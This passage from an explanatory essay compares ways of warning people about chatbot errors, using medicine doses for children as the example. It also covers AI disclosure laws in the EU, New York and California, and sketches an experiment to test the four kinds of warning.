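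General disclaimers had little effect in experiments, so users may have lost less from their disappearance than the figures suggest. Pataranutaporn's point about responsibility also applies to disclaimers themselves, because a notice to "check important information" still leaves the judging to the user. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

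### What the law requires chatbots to disclose

Legislators have mostly required a different notice, one telling people that they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make this clear unless it is obvious, and the Act set August 2026 as the starting date. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users of this at least every three hours during continued use. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and suggest that they take a break.

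These notices prevent one kind of deception, but they do little to help people judge when to rely on AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a dose already knows it is a machine, and learns nothing from the notice about whether the dose is right. Another California law, in force since January 2025, comes closer to what a patient needs. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, it must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

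Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders that a chatbot is not human can harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Many people who confide in a companion chatbot already know it is a machine, and may confide in it because a machine won't judge them. Reminding a lonely person that their one source of comfort isn't a person could make them feel lonelier. The argument draws on research into how people relate to chatbots, and nobody seems to have run a trial of the reminders that these laws require. Still, it suggests that a notice can hurt even when it is true and blames nobody. The same reminder might be harmless to somebody asking about a train and painful to somebody describing their loneliness, so its timing may matter as much as its wording.

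### Why a moralised warning is a blanket one

A warning that only careless parents ask chatbots about doses doesn't help a parent judge which doses to doubt, because the blame is for asking, whether the chatbot's answer is right or wrong. Someone who accepts the warning trusts chatbots less in general, like the user whose score fell from 77 to 68. Someone who rejects it, perhaps out of reactance, keeps following 90 per cent of the answers. Neither gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, Almog's freelancers used the AI less when an evaluator could see their use of it, but got no better at spotting its mistakes.

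Such a warning lowers users' scores more as AI improves. If the AI in the example were right on 95 questions instead of 80, cutting the share of its answers that the user follows from 90 to 60 per cent would lower the user's score by about 13 points instead of nine.

A warning could blame people for acting on an unchecked AI answer that might hurt somebody else, without blaming them for asking or for harmless uses. American and Canadian courts have assigned blame in a similar way, penalising lawyers who filed documents citing legal cases that a chatbot had invented. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the courts treated this as a professional's failure to verify, not as an excusable fault in the tool.

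People who think AI use should be judged in moral terms could add that people need a reason to check as well as knowing how. Yazan and colleagues' participants could open other sources with a click, but some never did. A duty to a child might persuade such people to check when a reminder doesn't, but it is unknown whether stating that duty alongside the suggested check makes anyone check more.

### One warning, written four ways

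The sentence "Chatbots can get medicine doses wrong" can lead into any of four kinds of advice.

| Version | What follows the opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Blaming | "Only a careless parent would ask one." |
| Commanding | "Never ask one for a dose." |
| General disclaimer | "Check important information." |
| Specific, with a check | "Before you give a dose, make sure the answer used your child's weight and the strength printed on your bottle. If it didn't, or you aren't sure, call the Poison Help line. It is free, day and night." |

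The best evidence for the blaming version of the warning is indirect. People who moralise AI use it less, and disapproval has helped to change habits that other people could see. The arguments against this version are that a parent who hides the question from the pharmacist loses the chance to have the answer checked, and that the warning doesn't help parents who ask a chatbot anyway. No one has tested how blaming people affects what they do with a chatbot's answer.

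The commanding version is short and easy to remember. A blanket rule makes sense only when mistakes are grave and a better source is available. This warning fits that case but doesn't name the source. Research on other health topics suggests that orders are slightly less persuasive than milder wording. Nobody has tested whether parents who read "never ask" phone a specialist, guess, or ask the chatbot and keep quiet about it.

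The general disclaimer had one clear success, in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, and a more doubtful one, on Bo and colleagues' logic questions. It is easy to add and contains no accusation. But the same warning nearly failed in the third experiment, the medical students took no notice of it, and people probably stop seeing a sentence that never changes. Its effect after months of daily use, on people with something at stake, is untested.

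The specific version is the most promising in principle, because it tells parents how a wrong answer might come about and what to compare. In Britain, for example, liquid paracetamol for children comes in strengths of 120 and 250 milligrams per 5 millilitres. An answer in millilitres that suits the weaker bottle would give about twice the intended dose from the stronger one. A parent can catch that mistake in seconds without knowing any medicine. Two findings support this approach. Describing an AI system's weak points helps people rely on it more appropriately, and frightening messages work better when they offer an effective response.

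The specific version has three problems. It is longer than the others, and the hidden answers in Bo and colleagues' experiment showed that effort puts people off. It depends on parents being willing to check, which varies greatly. Most seriously, an answer can pass both checks and still be wrong, because the chatbot has miscalculated or hasn't been told about another medicine the child is taking. A parent who has done the checks may then trust the answer more, as Fregosi and colleagues' participants trusted wrong suggestions that came with high confidence. Adding "These checks won't catch every mistake" might prevent that, or people might skip it. The specific version as a whole hasn't been tested on doses.

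An experiment could compare all four versions with the opening sentence alone. Parents would read one version, receive a chatbot's answer about a dose for an invented child, and choose to accept it, check it or phone someone. Half the answers would have to be right, because otherwise the experimenters again couldn't tell better judgement from mere distrust. Suppose 30 per cent of parents who read only the opening sentence accepted a wrong dose, and a good warning cut this to 20 per cent. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 290 parents in each group who saw a wrong answer. A similar number would have to see a right answer, to show how many right answers the warning led parents to reject.
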